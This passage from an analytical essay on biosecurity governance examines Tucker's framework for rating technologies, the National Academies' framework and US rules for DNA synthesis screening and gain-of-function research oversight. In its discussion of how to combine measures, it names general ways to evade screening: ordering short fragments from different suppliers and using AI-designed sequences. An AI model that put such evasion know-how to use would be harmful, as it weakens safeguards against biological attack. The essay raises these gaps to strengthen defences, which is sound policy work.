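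Tucker means the overall level as a rough estimate of whether a technology deserves further attention, and for most of the fourteen technologies the exact arithmetic makes no difference. A finer scale would not fix the remaining cases. It would help more to publish the four ratings beside the overall one, as Tucker does, and to state any overriding rule in advance, such as that a technology rated low for harm cannot rate above low overall.

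### The National Academies' framework

The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) decided against arithmetic altogether. The US Defense Department had asked it for a way to judge how worrying various uses of synthetic biology were. The committee drew on earlier frameworks, including Tucker's 2012 book, and settled on four factors:

- **Usability of the technology:** how easy it is to use, how fast it is developing, what barriers remain, and whether other technologies make it more powerful.
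- **Usability as a weapon:** whether someone could produce and deliver it, how many casualties it could cause, and how predictable the results would be.
- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise and resources that an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how far preventive measures, or a response after an attack, could limit the damage.

The first three factors largely overlap with Tucker's criteria, but the committee rated capabilities (things someone might do), while Tucker rated technologies. Rating capabilities makes it easier to account for combinations of technologies. In Tucker's table, RNA interference rates high for harm only because someone might combine it with a virus, and Sprinkle observes that many of the book's technologies complement one another. The National Academies committee explicitly included such combinations in its first factor.

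Mitigation is the main addition. Tucker partly covers it under magnitude, through the vulnerability of the targets, but treating it as a separate factor makes its effect visible. The committee placed three capabilities in its highest tier: re-creating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and using microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the human body. It included the first two because the technology was already so usable, and the third because it was so unfamiliar that existing defences might not work against it.

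A drawback of including mitigation is that the rating then depends on the state of medicine and public health as well as on the technology, so the same capability could deserve a different rating in a country with weaker hospitals. The committee also could not judge American defences well, because it had no access to classified information and did not survey the government's ability to respond. It based its mitigation ratings on what current science would allow.

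The committee discussed each capability under the four headings and then ranked all twelve against one another in five tiers. It did not try to create fixed scales or weights, because many of the factors overlap and assessors could easily count the same thing twice, as seems to have happened with magnetic stimulation. Modifying existing viruses was in the second tier, and creating entirely new pathogens was in the fourth. Human gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a population by inheritance and would need generations to have any effect, were at the bottom.

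Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018), an account of the committee's briefing, describes how the committee assessed one capability, modifying the microbes that live in the human body. The committee rated concern medium-high for the usability of the technology and high for mitigation. The capability still ended up in the middle tier because an attacker would need great expertise and would struggle to make introduced microbes persist. The committee expected concern to become high in the near future.

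For most of the capabilities, the committee listed such obstacles and the developments that would weaken them, and marked the developments that commercial demand was likely to bring about. The list is very useful to anyone who maintains a watch list, because it shows what to look for. The committee described its ranking as a snapshot, and two of its members and a colleague later reconsidered the 2018 assessment in light of newer research (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024, *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*).

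A relative ranking is easier to produce than an absolute one, because experts only have to agree that one capability is more worrying than another. But a ranking can't by itself show whether the top item calls for action, since something comes first even if nothing on the list is dangerous. Tucker's levels are at least meant to show this. Where the two assessments overlap, they agree reasonably well. Both give their top rating to the synthesis of known viruses and rate building organisms from new designs as less concerning. This agreement is only weak support for either assessment, because the committee had used Tucker's book.

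Neither assessment weighs a technology's benefits. Tucker leaves them for the later choice of measures, and the Academies committee considered them outside its task. A high rating in either scheme is therefore a reason to look more closely at a technology, but does not by itself justify restricting it.

### The dispute over intent

None of these criteria covers how likely anyone is to want to misuse the technology. Tucker accepts that intent is crucial, but in the 2012 book he presumes that some potential users are malicious. He explains that rating intent would require "speculation about human motives that is unsupported by the available evidence", particularly for terrorists and other non-state groups, in a passage quoted in Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association.

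Moodie finds this unsatisfactory. Intent is hard to assess, even for intelligence agencies, but Moodie does not think this justifies leaving it out of a risk assessment. The review also cites evidence from Tucker's own book. In the 1950s the British military turned an insecticide called Amiton into a nerve agent. According to the book's case study, this took the active efforts of a network of people in government and industry, and did not follow automatically from the chemical's toxicity. If misuse requires such efforts, a framework that takes them for granted ignores much of what determines whether misuse will happen.

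History partly supports Moodie's objection. Laboratories around the world have used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, since the 1980s. It is easy to obtain and fairly easy to use, yet Tucker found no public report that any state or terrorist group had used it for hostile purposes. Aum Shinrikyo owned a PCR machine but apparently used it only in a religious ceremony involving the leader's DNA. Gregory Koblentz, another arms-control scholar, suggests that biological and chemical terrorism is rare because few groups are motivated to attempt it, because it is harder than people assume, or both. A framework that rates only capability can account for the difficulty but not the lack of motivation.

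Tucker's position is still better for this stage of the process. Governments may take years to agree on controls, and a hostile group can form or change its plans much faster. A low rating for intent today would be a poor guide to the intentions of people who might have access to the technology once the controls were in place. The biologists and chemists who can judge a technology also have no special knowledge of terrorists' motives, so their rating of intent would be a guess, less informed than their other four ratings.

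Tucker is wrong to call the measure one of risk, because it omits the likelihood of an attack. The National Academies committee wrote of "concern" instead for this reason. It explained that it could not fully estimate the likelihood of harm without information about particular actors, and suggested that the Defense Department combine its findings with classified intelligence. This division of labour meets most of Moodie's objection, but it depends on officials actually combining the two, which outsiders cannot check.

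### Would other experts give the same ratings?

Moodie also asks whether a different group of equally qualified experts would have reached the same conclusions. Tucker's contributors discussed their ratings as a team, which Moodie counts in their favour, but the ratings remain subjective. This matters because the 2012 book recommends a new office, perhaps within the Executive Office of the President, that would use the framework to set policy priorities. The choice of experts could then affect which technologies receive money and restrictions.

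The ratings seem inconsistent even within Tucker's project. Combinatorial chemistry is rated medium for ease of misuse because it requires PhD-level expertise, while drugs that act on the brain are rated low because drug development requires PhD-level skills. Different authors wrote the two chapters, and they seem to have applied the scale differently. The results also changed between editions. In 2010, viral genome synthesis and microreactors both rated high for misuse risk and for governability, but Moodie reports that only microreactors did in the 2012 book.

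Few studies directly measure how much assessors agree. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. They read a description of each project, worked through questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5. They also considered eight possible safeguards, from extra training to stopping the project.

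Between eight and eleven experts assessed each of the four projects. For two projects, their ratings covered four of the scale's five points. Greene and colleagues had expected the experts to agree with one another more than the students did, but found no evidence of this. When asked what share of all synthetic biology research could be of dual-use concern, the experts gave answers from 3 to 100 percent.

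The experts also disagreed about what to do. Two experts chosen at random gave the same answer on about 60 percent of the safeguards, only slightly more than the 58 percent or so expected by chance. That chance figure assumes two people picking safeguards at random at the experts' average rate of 2.43 out of eight, who would agree mostly because both left the same ones out. Agreement on whether to modify or stop a project was higher, at 81 percent, largely because few experts wanted to do either.

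Two of the eight experts wanted to stop one project, which would use insects to carry bacteria-killing viruses to crops. Greene and colleagues calculate that if this proportion is typical, a randomly chosen committee of five would have a 24 percent chance of including nobody who held that view. Five is the minimum size for the committees that review such research at American institutions. Two institutions could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same project only because of who was on the committee.

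These figures probably overstate the disagreement in real reviews. The participants worked alone, could not ask the researchers for more information, and were rating borderline cases. Greene and colleagues expect groups to vary less. The participants also rated single projects, whereas Tucker's team rated whole technologies, so the figures do not apply directly to the team's ratings. Still, assessors most need a reliable method for borderline cases.

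Discussing risk estimates may not bring experts closer to agreement. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* describes a wildlife conservation exercise in which seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam, into the wild. They gave estimates, discussed them, and then estimated again. Disagreement increased for nine of the twenty quantities, decreased for seven and did not change for four. The discussion may still have improved the group's average estimate.

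Careful assessors can also disagree. The National Academies report notes that in 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence discussed genome editing alongside weapons of mass destruction, while Vogel and other scholars argued that synthetic biology had not fundamentally changed the threat, since an attacker could do as much harm more easily with a natural pathogen. Two assessors could agree on every technical fact and still give different ratings because one compares the technology with natural pathogens and the other does not.

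Greene and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down exactly what they think could be harmed and how, and form their own views privately before any discussion. They also recommend giving every reviewer the same background information, such as how often projects of this kind succeed. These steps would show whether experts disagreed about the facts, the baseline or how much risk to accept, though they would not make the experts agree. A panel using Tucker's criteria could do the same and publish the range of its ratings along with the overall level. Policymakers could then distinguish a technology that everyone rated medium from one that half the panel rated high and the other half low.

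## Judging whether a technology can be governed and choosing measures

Tucker has assessors rate governability separately from misuse risk, because a high misuse rating doesn't show whether any measure would work. They rate governability on five criteria, again as low, medium or high, but here a high rating means the technology is easier to control.

### The five criteria

*Embodiment* describes whether a technology consists of hardware, information or a mixture. Hardware rates high for governability because a government can register machines, license their makers and stop shipments at the border. Information rates low because people can pass it on without anyone noticing. Mixtures rate medium. Chemical microreactors are mostly hardware, while RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, takes know-how and only the equipment found in an ordinary molecular biology laboratory.

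*Maturity* is how far a technology has moved from basic research to general sale, and governability is highest in the middle. Early research rates low because nobody can yet judge the danger. A technology on general sale rates medium because it already has many owners. Tucker's "sweet spot" runs from advanced development to the first sales, when there are few makers and few buyers. In the review for the Arms Control Association, Moodie argues instead that measures could have their greatest impact in the early stages, while developers can still steer the technology away from danger. The best stage probably depends on the measure, because a regulator needs a defined product, while a funder can attach conditions to a grant before anyone knows what the product will be.

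*Convergence* is the number of disciplines a technology combines. More disciplines mean a lower rating, because regulators have to reach the professional community of each one, and these communities differ in their jargon and their awareness of misuse.

A fast *rate of advance* also lowers the rating, since rules fall behind. But a slow pace is not always reassuring. Tucker adds that some technologies improve gradually, and their potential for misuse becomes obvious only when they cross a threshold of speed or capacity.

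Wide *international diffusion* lowers the rating because governments then have to harmonize their rules. In 2010 about twenty companies in Europe, the United States, Japan and China sold microreactors, whereas any country with a pharmaceutical industry could develop drugs that act on the brain.

None of the five criteria directly measures whether a technology depends on something only a few people can supply. Tucker raises the point under convergence, using synthetic biology as the example. Synthetic biology draws on several fields, but all of its practitioners need machine-made DNA. Such a bottleneck can make a technology governable even if it scores badly on everything else.

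### From ratings to measures

Tucker's report ends with a procedure in eight steps:

1. Monitor universities, government and industry for technologies with a potential for misuse.
2. Rate each technology's misuse risk.
3. If the risk is low, keep watching, with no urgent need for measures.
4. If the risk is medium or high, rate governability.
5. If governability is low, rely mainly on normative measures.
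6. If it is medium, consider soft law as well.
7. If it is high, consider the full range, including hard law.
8. Compare the costs and benefits of the possible measures, and choose a package that reduces the risk at an acceptable cost and that the major stakeholders will accept.

Tucker also provides a menu of measures, arranged by the kind of measure and its target. The table gives a selection.

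| Target | Hard law | Soft law | Normative measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Treaties, export controls, sanctions | Coalitions that coordinate export controls | International norms |
| Institutions | Registration, on-site inspections | Industry standards, biosafety committees | Outreach |
| Individuals | Security vetting | Voluntary guidelines | Codes of conduct, channels for whistleblowers |
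| Products | Licensing, controls on listed pathogens | Technical standards, screening of DNA orders | Training sales staff to know their customers |
| Knowledge | Classification | Review before publication | Openness and information-sharing |

Before adding new measures, policymakers should find out which rules already exist and how well officials enforce them. They should then estimate how much each new measure would reduce the risk, what it would cost, and which benefits of the technology it would sacrifice. Tucker expects bias in both directions, with developers playing down distant risks and others exaggerating the risk of a catastrophe because it would be so terrible. Even for a highly governable technology, hard law may not be the best choice, because treaties take years to negotiate and may be too rigid for a field that changes quickly.

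Requiring major stakeholders to accept the package is realistic, since an industry that rejects a rule can often block or weaken it. But the requirement comes close to giving those stakeholders a veto. For example, a supplier whose customers value it because it doesn't question them will never find customer checks acceptable.

### How the fourteen technologies came out

Tucker's team rated the governability of all fourteen technologies, including those whose low misuse risk would have ended the procedure at step 3. The 2010 results form a matrix:

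| Misuse risk | Low governability | Medium governability | High governability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | DNA shuffling and directed evolution; drugs that act on the brain | Combinatorial chemistry and screening | Synthesis of viral genomes; chemical microreactors |
| Medium | RNA interference; rational vaccine design | Protein engineering; bioregulators and peptide synthesis | None |
| Low | Synthetic biology with standard parts | Personal genomics; aerosol vaccines | Gene therapy; transcranial magnetic stimulation |

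Tucker considered specific measures both necessary and feasible in the near term for only five technologies, those rated medium or high on both scales. In the final chapter of the 2012 book, Tucker and Kirk Bansak gave top priority to microreactors, by then the only technology rated high on both scales. Synthesis of viral genomes, combinatorial chemistry, drugs that act on the brain, protein engineering, and peptide bioregulators came next.

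In the two years after 2010, the governability rating for drugs that act on the brain rose from low, which made soft law worth considering for them. Nothing obvious about the drugs changed in that time, so the assessors had probably changed their minds.

The individual ratings from 2010 show that the scoring left considerable room for judgment. The averages use the same 1-to-3 scale as those for misuse risk. A high rating always means that the technology is easier to govern, so a fast-moving technology gets a low rating for rate of advance.

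| Technology | Embodiment | Maturity | Convergence | Rate of advance | Diffusion | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical microreactors | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | 2.6 | High |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 2.4 | High |
| Aerosol vaccines | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | 2.4 | Medium |
| Gene therapy | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium | 2.2 | High |
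| Synthesis of viral genomes | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | 2.0 | High |
| Combinatorial chemistry and screening | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 2.0 | Medium |
| Peptide synthesis | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.8 | Medium |
| Protein engineering | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 1.8 | Medium |
| Personal genomics | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.8 | Medium |
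| Bioregulators | Low | High | Medium | Low | Low | 1.6 | Medium |
| DNA shuffling and directed evolution | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | 1.6 | Low |
| RNA interference | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | 1.4 | Low |
| Synthetic biology with standard parts | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.4 | Low |
| Drugs that act on the brain | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | 1.4 | Low |
| Rational vaccine design | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | 1.2 | Low |

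The average predicts the overall rating less well for governability than for misuse risk. In three pairs of technologies, both members have the same average but different overall ratings: magnetic stimulation and aerosol vaccines (2.4), viral genome synthesis and combinatorial chemistry (2.0), and bioregulators and DNA shuffling (1.6). Tucker concedes that the overall levels are less clear-cut for governability because not all the criteria relate to it in a simple way.

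Some ratings depend on facts outside the five criteria. Gene therapy rates high partly because regulators already oversee its use in patients. Magnetic stimulation also rates high, although its chapter describes its governability as "fairly low" because exported machines are hard to monitor.

Viral genome synthesis gets a high rating for embodiment, although the report describes it as a mixture of machines and know-how, which should rate medium. With that correction, its average falls to 1.8. The overall rating of high still seems right to me, even though the average doesn't support it. In 2010, about fifty companies worldwide made gene-length DNA, and anyone who wanted to build a virus from its published sequence would have found it much easier to buy DNA from them than to manage without them. The assessors seem to have recognized this bottleneck, although their scale had no way to record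 it.

### Gene synthesis: from warning to policy

Gene synthesis has since gone through every stage of the procedure, though not in the planned order. The warning came in 2002, when scientists in New York built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the result did not surprise specialists but changed the policy debate because it showed that people could make a virus without starting from a live one.

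Tucker describes a technology's development as a stream, with several points at which to intervene. For gene synthesis, a government could register new DNA synthesizers (upstream), license the companies that make DNA to order (midstream) or screen each order for dangerous sequences (downstream). Registration would show who owns a machine but not what they make with it. Screening would catch a suspicious sequence only if the buyer ordered it from a company that screens.

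In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. This early use of hard law was poorly targeted. It covered any virus with more than 85 percent of the smallpox sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus used as the vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious felony. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing the law.

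That same year a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. The advisory board wanted common screening standards, with government funding only for researchers who bought from companies that met them. A working group of officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easy to update and required no new regulatory system. Tucker's last step allows this kind of choice, in which soft law is used for a technology that hard law could have governed.

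The companies also disagreed among themselves over cost. As Epstein and colleagues recount, one industry group wanted human experts to examine suspicious matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a list of sequences, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months, after criticism. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

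In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, eighteen years after the advisory board suggested it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision or replacement within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

### Screening at the end of 2026

Under the new U.S. policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what suppliers must do: verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a verified system, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart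 from limited offline use.

The 2024 rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

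In Tucker's terms, this is close to hard law for people who take federal money, but it does not bind anyone else, so privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

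Such a law would probably meet Tucker's test of acceptability. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, since firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. Congress may still not pass a law, because it passes few bills of any kind. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

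Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. The European Commission has proposed a screening mandate with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the industry's voluntary scheme. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes.

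This patchwork supports Moodie's criticism that the 2012 book paid too little attention to how far these technologies had already spread. People who intend harm will probably work where oversight is weakest. Tucker does list several ways to spread rules between countries, including treaties, coalitions of like-minded governments, national laws that others copy, and industry agreements. Mehta and Hopkins hope trade will spread them. American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a rule for the whole American market would bind foreign suppliers who wanted to sell there. It might reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, but buyers could still turn to suppliers the rule didn't cover.

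### Dangerous technologies that are hard to govern

Step 5 can lead to weaker measures for more dangerous technologies. DNA shuffling, which recombines fragments of related genes to produce new variants, rates high for misuse risk but low for governability, so it is assigned mainly education and codes of conduct, the weakest measures available. A less dangerous technology such as protein engineering qualifies for stronger ones.

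There is a good argument against requiring a licence for DNA shuffling. Laboratories all over the world can do it with basic skills and standard equipment, so inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for. Applying would take up honest researchers' time without stopping anyone planning an attack, who would simply not apply. The rule would impose a large burden and prevent very little, and officials might come to believe they had dealt with the problem. Codes of conduct are much less burdensome, and Tucker argues that even measures that become less effective over time can leave lasting norms of behaviour.

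Tucker's own cases suggest that governability can change, whereas this argument assumes it is fixed. Synthetic biology with standard parts was rated low for governability partly because its practitioners had chosen to give all legitimate researchers open access to their registry of parts. They could have reversed that decision. Tucker observes that the registry could restrict access and require security vetting.

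Technologies that look intangible can also have bottlenecks. RNA interference rates low for governability, but in 2010 about twenty firms worldwide supplied custom reagents for it, about as many as sold microreactors, which rate high. If someone planning to misuse the technique needed those reagents, the suppliers could check their customers. Tucker's table includes the number of firms but not this conclusion.

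Designers can also make a technology more governable. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, cited in a footnote in Tucker's report, proposed DNA synthesizers that would be technically incapable of making pathogen sequences. The 2026 rule for benchtop machines applies much the same idea, with a verified screener providing the check. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has more recently shown that it can watermark AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, which could help DNA suppliers judge an order. The watermark would only help with proteins from tools whose developers had adopted it.

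Finally, a law can restrict a use even if nobody can restrict the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers unlisted agents too. Mark Wheelis, whose proposals Tucker discusses, wanted to close legal loopholes that might allow the use of incapacitating chemicals. This change would apply hard law to drugs that act on the brain, for which the 2010 procedure recommended mainly normative measures. It would restrain governments more than terrorists, but governments are more likely to develop such weapons.

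Step 5 is therefore sound advice against passing unenforceable rules. But before settling for codes of conduct, policymakers should look for a supply that only a few firms control, a design change that manufacturers could make, and a harmful use that is still legal. They should do this early, because a lock on new DNA synthesizers, for example, does not affect the machines that laboratories already own.

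### Putting a package together

Moodie's main criticism of the last step is that the book repeatedly recommends tailored packages of measures but provides "virtually no discussion" of how to choose and combine them. The book does observe that formal regulation is more likely to be worthwhile when a technology is more governable. Moodie agrees, but doubts that this will help a policymaker much.

The complaint is fair, although the 2010 report does list possible measures and give a few examples. For peptides, it suggests measures aimed at companies that make them in large quantities, at manufacturers of peptide synthesizers, and at the scientists and firms that use the products. But it does not explain what each measure would miss without the others, which policymakers need to know to combine them.

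Gene synthesis shows why the combination matters. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 percent screen, that 90 percent of those recognize a dangerous order, and that a malicious buyer chooses suppliers at random. The first supplier the buyer tries would have a 72 percent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of stopping the order.

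If a supplier only refuses the order, the buyer can try another. The chance that at least one of three suppliers fills the order is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63 percent, and with five suppliers it is about 81 percent. Screening alone would therefore delay a persistent buyer but probably not stop one. If every supplier that stops an order also reports it, the buyer has only a 28 percent chance of obtaining the DNA without being reported, however many suppliers there are. Reporting adds little to the cost of screening and makes it far more effective.

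The calculation also assumes that the buyer does not know which suppliers screen orders. A buyer who knew could go straight to one that does not, and the 72 percent would fall to zero. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to avoid making it easy to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts to some extent with the new American policy, which requires a public list of approved suppliers, because a supplier's absence from the list suggests that it may not screen. Researchers need the list to comply, so getting more suppliers onto it is a better remedy than withdrawing it.

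One way to build a package of measures is to ask how someone would get around each one and whether another covers the gap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that a buyer could order many fragments too short for screening from different suppliers and join them, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*. The 2024 rules would have partly addressed this problem in October 2026 by requiring detection of short sequences that someone could assemble into a dangerous one. AI tools open another gap by making it easier to design sequences that resemble nothing on a list. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening based only on lists could soon be obsolete, and NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

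Screening rules cannot close some gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also cites, notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. Tucker's menu includes neither because it covers only measures that govern a technology. When a technology is dangerous and hard to govern, preparing for its misuse may be a better use of money than another code of conduct.

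## Case-by-case review of life-science research in the United States

A laboratory can alter a pathogen without ordering any suspicious DNA, so someone also has to review the experiment itself. In the United States, the agencies that fund research are mainly responsible for that review. Since 2012, the government has repeatedly changed which projects they must review, who reviews them, and what happens to those that look dangerous.

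### Fifteen agents and seven effects

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 did not spread easily between people but was estimated to kill about 60 percent of those who caught it. Supporters thought the work valuable because it showed which kinds of mutation to look for in nature. Critics feared an accident and worried that publication would help someone repeat the work. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such experiments until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

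The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the standing board that Fink's committee had proposed, first asked the journals to leave out key details. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, it supported publication. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had planned the second meeting to reach that result. He also said that some experts who briefed the board had a conflict of interest because their own laboratories did similar work. NIH had funded both studies, and its staff ran the board. None of this proves that the second decision was wrong. Few people outside the field could judge the experiments, and later policies have also faced the difficulty of finding reviewers who are both expert and disinterested.

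That same month the government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. A second policy, in 2014, shifted much of the work to universities and other research institutions and required each to set up a committee called an institutional review entity.

A project came under these policies if it used one of fifteen listed agents and toxins and the researchers could expect it to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread. If the committee then judged that the results posed a significant threat, the researcher had to write a risk mitigation plan. The plan could include changing the experiment, adding security measures, or testing whether existing drugs and vaccines still worked, according to *High Risk Research*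 (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

The list of agents made the rule easy to apply, since a researcher could see at once whether a project might qualify. But the list left out most pathogens, including mousepox and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The mousepox experiment that had done much to start the debate would therefore not have needed a review.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

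In October 2014, after the bird flu dispute and several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but officials worried about changes that made these viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects and contracts it believed the pause covered.

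Whether the pause covered a project depended on what officials thought its experiments would add to a virus. At the time, NIH was funding research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, through the EcoHealth Alliance. The research produced modified viruses that could infect human cells, and some critics argue that the pause should have applied to it. Defenders of the decision reply that the unmodified virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the policy that followed. Although they agree about what the virus could do, the two sides disagree about the baseline for judging enhancement, much as assessors of whole technologies disagree about baselines.

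U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* alleges that the NIH scientists who considered a Wuhan proposal in 2016 relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. The group campaigns on this subject and interprets the emails as unfavourably as it can. Still, the first safeguard at the time was an informal committee inside the funding agency, which is a weak arrangement even if its members reached the right answer.

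In January 2017 the White House described what a permanent review should contain, and in December the health department became the only department to adopt one. The review applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that could already spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness and death, and that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. The policy had no list of agents, so NIH institutes referred any proposal they thought might qualify to a group of department-level reviewers, who examined the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely before NIH could fund the research.

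### What the reviews caught

GAO reports that NIH referred four projects to the department between 2018 and July 2025. Three went ahead as candidates for funding after researchers modified them or removed parts, and the fourth received no money. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but found no safer feasible way to answer the same scientific question.

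The published figures for each system count different things:

| System | What brought a project in | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | A listed agent and a listed effect | About 200 to 300 NIH proposals and projects a year with a listed agent, December 2017 to June 2024 |
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Selected work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 18 letters to 14 institutions |
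| Framework of 2017 | An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | 4 projects referred since 2018 |
| Executive order of May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | 40 projects paused in 2025, and several more since |

The 200 to 300 NIH projects a year are those that used a listed agent, and many may have raised no concern. The four referrals are even harder to interpret. Perhaps very little research of this kind existed, or perhaps NIH rarely recognized it. When a committee at the infectious disease institute decided that a proposal needed department-level review, the researchers could accept the review, drop or change the experiment, or submit a new proposal. Experiments dropped at that point are not among the four, even though the framework had worked as intended. The department did not publish how many researchers withdrew, so outsiders can't tell how effectively the framework screened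 proposals.

In 2023 GAO recommended that the department adopt standard terms so that its agencies would identify these proposals consistently. It also recommended telling the public what expertise the reviewers had and how they applied their criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted on either recommendation. According to GAO's 2026 report, the health agencies were already sending the White House the outcomes of DURC reviews and the safeguards chosen. Publishing a version without sensitive details would have taken little extra work.

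Practice also differed within the department. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they had not rejected any pathogen project because of its risks, while the department's preparedness office, ASPR, refuses gain-of-function proposals as a rule.

In 2023, the advisory board criticized the scope of the 2017 framework, which had focused on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly lethal. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the board had begun a review in January 2020 but suspended it so that members could work on the pandemic. Covid kills a small fraction of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it caused a global disaster, so the board proposed reviewing work on less lethal pathogens as well. It also wanted to end the framework's blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. The epidemiologist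 Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that an earlier draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed.

### Two categories, then a ban

The Biden administration accepted much of this in May 2024, in a policy that merged the DURC rules with the 2017 framework. Category 1 was DURC with a longer list of agents, which included every pathogen and toxin under the government's select agent rules. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever the starting organism, and the threshold was now "moderate to severe disease". The institution and the funding agency would review both categories, and the agency's parent department would also review Category 2.

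*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reports that these rules were narrower than a proposal circulated the year before. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he regretted how little the public would learn about risky projects. In an opinion article summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a group of experts called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science but objected that it covered only federally funded work.

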